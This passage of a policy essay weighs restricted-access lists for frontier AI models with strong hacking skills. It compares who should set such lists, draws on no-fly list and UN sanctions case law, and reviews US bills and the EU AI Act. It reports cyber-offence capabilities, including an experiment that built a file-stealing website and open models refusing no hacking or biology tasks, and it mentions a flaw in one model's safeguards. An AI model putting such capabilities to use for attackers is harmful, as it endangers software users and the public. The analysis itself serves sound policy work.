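Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by removing hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). If AISI tested that version, the model kept a lot of hacking ability, possibly because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse for everyone.

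### Is the delay worth having?

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restrictions on closed models have become pointless. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and Uren takes this to mean that governments no longer expect to keep these abilities away from attackers. But organisations would also need this warning if restrictions could delay attackers by only a few months. AISI treats such a delay as time for defenders to prepare.

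Nathan Lambert, who had criticised Fable 5's hidden limits, has questioned how much harm the delay prevented. In early autumn, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. When he made this argument, GLM-5.3, which he considered comparably good at hacking, had been available for over a month with little public sign of disaster.

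A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written at the end of that month, Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert mentions an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users just by having them visit it. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit such a site, Lambert points out, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

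The lack of a disaster in September fits Lambert's view, but it also fits the view that the delay worked. GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months after Glasswing began, and Glasswing's partners had spent that time fixing flaws. An attacker with Mythos Preview in April would have faced software that nobody had yet checked with a similar model. The October disclosures are ambiguous too, because defenders finding and reporting flaws would produce the same surge.

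A five-month lead, about 150 days, covers the usual 90 days for a developer to fix a reported flaw plus two months for users to install the fix. That is probably enough for a browser that updates itself. It is much less useful to a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system, or to an open-source project whose maintainer can't keep up with the reports.

The length of the lead should also determine how long an allowlist lasts. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro is now available to download, refusing someone access to Mythos 5 prevents much less harm than it did in June. Restrictions do more good on newer models whose abilities attackers can't get elsewhere. A sensible allowlist would therefore become looser for older models as open ones catch up, provided tests show that the open models are as useful to an attacker.

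There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. A test like this can show that a model gives good answers, but not how much those answers would help someone who lacks laboratory skills.

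A few months also give defenders less time to prepare against a biological attack. They can't patch people's immune systems or develop a vaccine in advance for an unknown threat. One defence, the new American policy on DNA screening, will not take full effect until October 2027.

The delay may still be worthwhile even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because it postpones the added risk. Suppose open access to a model added a 0.1% chance per year of a pandemic costing $10 trillion. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, so a five-month delay would save about $4.2 billion. That would justify inconveniencing many biologists, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1% probability, which nobody has measured. If the true probability were a hundred times smaller, the delay would save $42 million and could easily cost more than that in lost research.

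## Who should set the lists

Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos 5, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department overruled it. Neither had published criteria that an outsider could check. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it.

Setting a list takes two judgements. The first is whether a capability is dangerous enough to restrict, which is largely a technical question. The second is who may have access anyway, which depends on evidence about those people. An organisation can be good at one and poor at the other.

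### The developer

Developers have drawn up most of the lists so far. RUSI traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with selected partners because it feared people would use such models for disinformation.

The best argument for letting developers set the lists is that they are the first to learn what a model can do. Anthropic's staff noticed Mythos Preview's capabilities before anyone outside the company had used it. A developer also sees how customers use its model, so it can spot misuse and close an account within minutes, which no government agency can do from outside.

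The main weakness is that the developer earns money from each customer it admits, and it can favour large customers or put competitors at a disadvantage. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, for instance, affected some of Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for the limits, but an outsider could not tell those reasons from commercial ones.

Neither of the two leading developers claims final authority. Anthropic accepts a statutory power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That power is a veto over models, and a company could consistently accept it while insisting on choosing its own customers. OpenAI objected to government approval of users becoming the long-term default, but it still chooses the first users of its own most dangerous models.

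### The executive branch

A government may know that a plausible security firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which no business registration or professional certificate would reveal. It can also track applicants across companies, so an attacker whom OpenAI turned away could not simply apply to Anthropic. Developers seem to value this information, since Anthropic reviews applicants for its highest tier of cyber access jointly with the US government.

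But the executive can act without explaining itself. In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office after the June directive, even House members had to ask the Commerce Department which "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied, and how it would apply them in future. They wanted an answer by 26 June, which was also the day the department approved its first list of Mythos users.

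People also disagree about whether companies have a real choice. The Center for American Progress considers official approval a licence in practice, and points to a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news".

A formal licensing system could leave companies and users with more rights than a voluntary process, even though it sounds stricter. A company that receives an order can challenge it in court, as one of Anthropic's customers did in June. If a company has agreed to a request, there may be no order to challenge, and a customer who loses access as a result has even weaker grounds to sue.

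### A regulator under statute

In August, a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security because customers would still have reason to rely on American models and the government could still act quickly in a real emergency.

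The best comparison of the options is *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), though it addresses a related problem, how to make developers protect their models from theft and misuse. It rates four possible arrangements for AI, drawing on expert interviews and a study of seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

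| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that a regulator enforces under a new law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

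These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and user lists differ from security standards because much of the burden falls on people who never get access. But Mitch and colleagues' explanation of why regimes fail still applies to user lists. They found that compliance suffers when a regime lacks a capable institution, clear requirements, checks or penalties. The White House's list of trusted partners has no published requirements, so applicants who want to comply have no stated rules to follow.

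A regulator's main weakness is that it is slow. A bill introduced in July would have given a new AI regulator 180 days to write its first rules. About five months after Mythos 5 was released, Moonshot published a model that matched it on several tests. A regulator that wrote a separate rule for each dangerous model would often finish after the capability had become freely available, so it would need general criteria it could apply within days.

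Regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, questions whether governments should intervene in model releases, partly because a captured regulator might approve only a few. It adds that if governments do intervene, companies need a predictable process and standards they can read in advance.

### Standards bodies and consortia

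A scientific body could take over the technical part of setting the lists, as NIST has for synthetic DNA. It could decide which AI hacking or biology skills need restricted access, and other experts could repeat its tests and dispute the results.

A panel of computer scientists can establish whether a model writes working exploits, but its expertise would be of little help in choosing users, because it has no special insight into whether, for example, a security firm in Kuala Lumpur is honest. Even the technical results can be unreliable. RUSI notes that developers describe many of their own evaluations as harmless stand-ins for real attacks, and say the results are sensitive to noise and to the tools the model gets.

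Private auditors are a related option. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, because he thinks they should not assess themselves. His objection also applies to agreements that depend on a company's goodwill. An audit proves little if the developer can choose its auditor, limit what the auditor sees and end the audit at will.

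An industry consortium could spare customers from being vetted by every company, and could stop a rejected attacker from trying one developer after another. Mitch and colleagues think that companies might follow their own shared rules more sincerely than a government's, and that companies know best what is workable. RUSI argues that a common standard would also give developers, who now each negotiate alone with the government, firmer grounds for resisting improper pressure.

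However, nearly all members of the DNA industry's gene synthesis consortium failed the 1918 influenza test despite their shared rules. In a consortium, competitors also jointly decide whom to refuse, which can breach antitrust law and could leave a wrongly refused customer with no other provider.

### Several governments together

The American list leaves everyone else dependent on American officials. RUSI says the June shutdown showed allies that they could lose a frontier model overnight, and that it encouraged British and European plans to build their own models. If several governments set the list together, a hospital in Lyon could go through one vetting process that every participating country recognised. Each government would also find it harder to use the list as a trade weapon.

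There has been little progress towards this. Leaders of the G7 countries met executives from Anthropic and other AI companies in June, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusions. The models run mostly under American law, so the US government would have to give up a power it has only just started to use. The first change to the chemical weapons schedules came only after 23 years, which suggests that agreement can also be slow even when everyone accepts the goal.

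### The case against a gatekeeper

David Sacks, the investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blames Anthropic for much of the alarm. O'Brien quotes him as saying that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, came to Washington and "spiked the cortisol level" by describing Mythos as a cyber weapon. Sacks also conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning, because the model had advanced hacking abilities.

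His position is less absolute than that remark suggests. He reportedly opposed a draft of the June executive order, then supported it after officials shortened the review period. His main objection seems to be that reviews delay American companies but not foreign ones. That argument gets stronger as open-weight models catch up, and it is weakest for a capability that only one or two American companies have.

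OpenAI and Anthropic were both vetting users before officials took an interest in their lists, and would probably continue without government involvement. For a model on a company's own servers, opposing government control of access therefore usually means letting the developer decide who gets access.

### What a court required of the no-fly list

Governments have long kept secret lists of people, and courts have examined some of them closely. The US no-fly list is a denylist of users. Until 2014, a traveller whom an airline turned away could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but its reply neither confirmed nor denied that the person was on the list.

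Thirteen American citizens and permanent residents sued in *Latif v. Holder*. In June 2014, Judge Anna Brown weighed the harm to the travellers, the risk of error, the value of better procedures and the government's interest in security. She ruled that the complaints process violated the travellers' right to due process. The government had to tell them whether they were on the list, give reasons detailed enough for them to answer, and consider their responses.

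Brown allowed officials to keep some information secret. They could write an unclassified summary, or show classified evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. They could withhold more in a particular case if national security required it, but had to justify doing so.

That October, the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. In 2015 it changed the process for all citizens and permanent residents. They can now find out whether they are on the list, ask for a summary of the reasons and respond in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. The summary may leave out a lot, and travellers get no live hearing and can't question witnesses. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the new process in 2019.

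The reform reached few of the people on the list. According to 2016 figures from Senator Dianne Feinstein's office, the list had about 81,000 names. Fewer than 1,000 belonged to citizens or permanent residents, and the others still had no right to know whether they were on it.

Telling people why they are on a list matters partly because some errors are very simple. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was put on the no-fly list because an FBI agent misread a form in 2004 and ticked the wrong boxes. It took a lawsuit and about nine years to establish this. Ibrahim could not have known what to correct, since nobody had told her what the government believed.

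The ruling doesn't apply directly to AI models. Due process binds the government, so a customer whom OpenAI refuses has no such claim against the company. People also have a stronger interest in being able to fly than in using a particular chatbot. A due process claim would be more plausible if officials chose the users, especially if they took access away from someone who already had it, as the June directive did. A firm that officials never put on an allowlist would find it harder to show that it had lost anything.

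### Kadi and the UN's ombudsperson

In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets as a result. Neither body gave him the evidence or a hearing.

The EU's highest court annulled the freeze on Kadi's assets in September 2008. It held that European courts must review such measures even when the EU is carrying out a Security Council decision. But it left the freeze in place for three months to give officials time to repair the procedure. They sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2010, and the highest court upheld the annulment in July 2013.

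The 2013 judgment required more than notice. If a listed person disputes the reasons, the burden is on the authorities to show that at least one of them has a solid factual basis and is enough to justify the listing. Officials may withhold evidence from him for security reasons, but the court must then decide how far it can rely on evidence he couldn't answer.

Kadi was already off the UN list by the time of that judgment. The Security Council had created an independent ombudsperson in December 2009, partly because of pressure from such cases. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, 11 years after he was listed, following the ombudsperson's review of his petition.

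The ombudsperson collects information from governments for up to four months, discusses the case with the petitioner and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Originally, a single member of the committee could block a removal. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. If the committee is undecided, the name now comes off the list by default. Removal from the US Entity List, by contrast, still requires a unanimous vote.

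By the early 2020s, the process had removed about 60 people and 28 organisations, and more than two thirds of the petitions decided had succeeded. People with good cases are more likely to petition, so this rate doesn't mean that two thirds of the whole list was wrong. The ombudsperson also considers whether a listing is justified now, so some of those removed may have belonged on the list at first and changed later.

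The UN ombudsperson handles appeals from people on the sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, but most other UN sanctions lists have no ombudsperson. Governments can decline to share classified evidence with the ombudsperson. The post was also vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018, and an appeal process that depends on one official can stop working if nobody appoints a successor.

### The bills in Congress and the EU's AI Act

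Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would write federal control of advanced models into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who checks the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Blocks dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards |
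| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve an advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Blocks models that are unacceptably dangerous or fail its safety standards |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The EU's AI Office, or independent experts on its behalf | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

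All four mainly address whether a developer may release a model, and none sets out how a hospital or a penetration tester could qualify for access to a restricted one. If Congress passed any of the three bills as written, the government would have a lawful way to stop the release of a future model like Mythos, but it might still choose the model's early users through unpublished criteria.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public safeguards for emergencies, at least in the version that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. (Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.) The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how an emergency order would work:

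1. The Commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. A provisional order can then restrict the model for up to 45 days. It must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.
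4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
5. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Under these rules, the June directive would have been much harder to defend. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with cyber weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", so Anthropic's evidence that eight other models could provide the same help would have been relevant. But the customers might not have got Fable 5 back any sooner, because the ban lasted 18 days and a provisional order can last up to 45.

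The July bill would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not have used export law instead, though they might have tried to justify using it by citing a different purpose, such as stopping foreign competitors from copying the model.

An emergency order could still produce a list of users. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Trahan's office, defines deployment in terms of making a model available to third parties, and the secretary could restrict deployment without banning it, so an order could presumably allow some customers and exclude others, as Commerce did with Annex A. The summary gives no criteria for choosing customers, and it gives the right to a hearing to the developer, so an excluded customer would depend on the developer to object on its behalf.

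The regulator may also lack independence. The July bill puts the new office under an appointee of the Commerce secretary and gives the emergency powers to the secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint in its title. All three bills rely on the department that issued the June directive and held back the approved Entity List names. A statute would limit what the department's leaders could do and let courts review their reasons, but the same political appointees would still make many of the decisions.

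Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would go furthest in requiring permission. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Formalising the practice would at least settle whether approval is voluntary.

The SAFE AI Act has the only current Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it combines strong oversight with due process and limits the emergency power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but point out that the power to halt a model would begin almost at once, while most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.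 The government could therefore use its emergency power for more than a year before most of the ordinary standards applied.

The European law already sets out the AI Office's powers publicly. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the models or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the EU market. RUSI contrasts these powers with the American order's classified threshold. It also notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, so a clear legal power doesn't guarantee cooperation.

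### Choices in designing a list

Senators, developers and the coalition that wrote to the White House in September all want public rules. But publishing the rules can help attackers, who can set out to earn a recent CVE credit if they know it strengthens an application. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing what applicants must show while keeping secret how they check it. Banks similarly tell customers which documents to bring but don't explain how they detect forgeries.

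Lists differ in who hears appeals. Complaints about the no-fly list go back to the government that made it, whereas the UN's ombudsperson is separate from the committee. The July FRONTIER bill would allow appeals to a court, but that would be too slow and expensive for most people a trusted access programme refuses. A small independent panel could handle many of those cases. If 10,000 refused applicants appealed each year and each case took five hours at $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $5 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. Persuading the company to accept the panel's decisions would be harder.

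Expiry dates have opposite effects on restrictions and approvals. When a restriction on a capability expires, access opens unless somebody renews it, which suits a hacking skill that open-weight models will soon have. A user whose approval expires loses access until somebody checks them again. Short approvals catch people whose circumstances have changed, but create repeated work for honest users. The July bill's 90-day limit applies to restrictions on models, not to customers' approvals.

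Every candidate has conflicts of interest. Under the July bill, the largest developers would hire their own verification organisations, much as companies hire financial auditors. The government would license these organisations, and Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report on their independence every year. A verifier would still have a reason to please the company that pays it. Developers could also keep the staff who sell access out of decisions about who gets it.

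Officials may soon need similar rules. O'Brien reports that Trump has raised the idea of the government owning stakes in leading AI companies. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit from OpenAI's success while helping to decide who could buy from Anthropic.

Finally, the list of capabilities can be separate from the list of users. A technical body could decide which capabilities to restrict, and a developer or security agency could vet the people who want access to them. This would make mistakes easier to trace, because a company could dispute whether a model is dangerous without also having to defend its customers. In June the Commerce Department combined the two decisions when it responded to a possible flaw in Fable 5's safeguards by banning foreign users.
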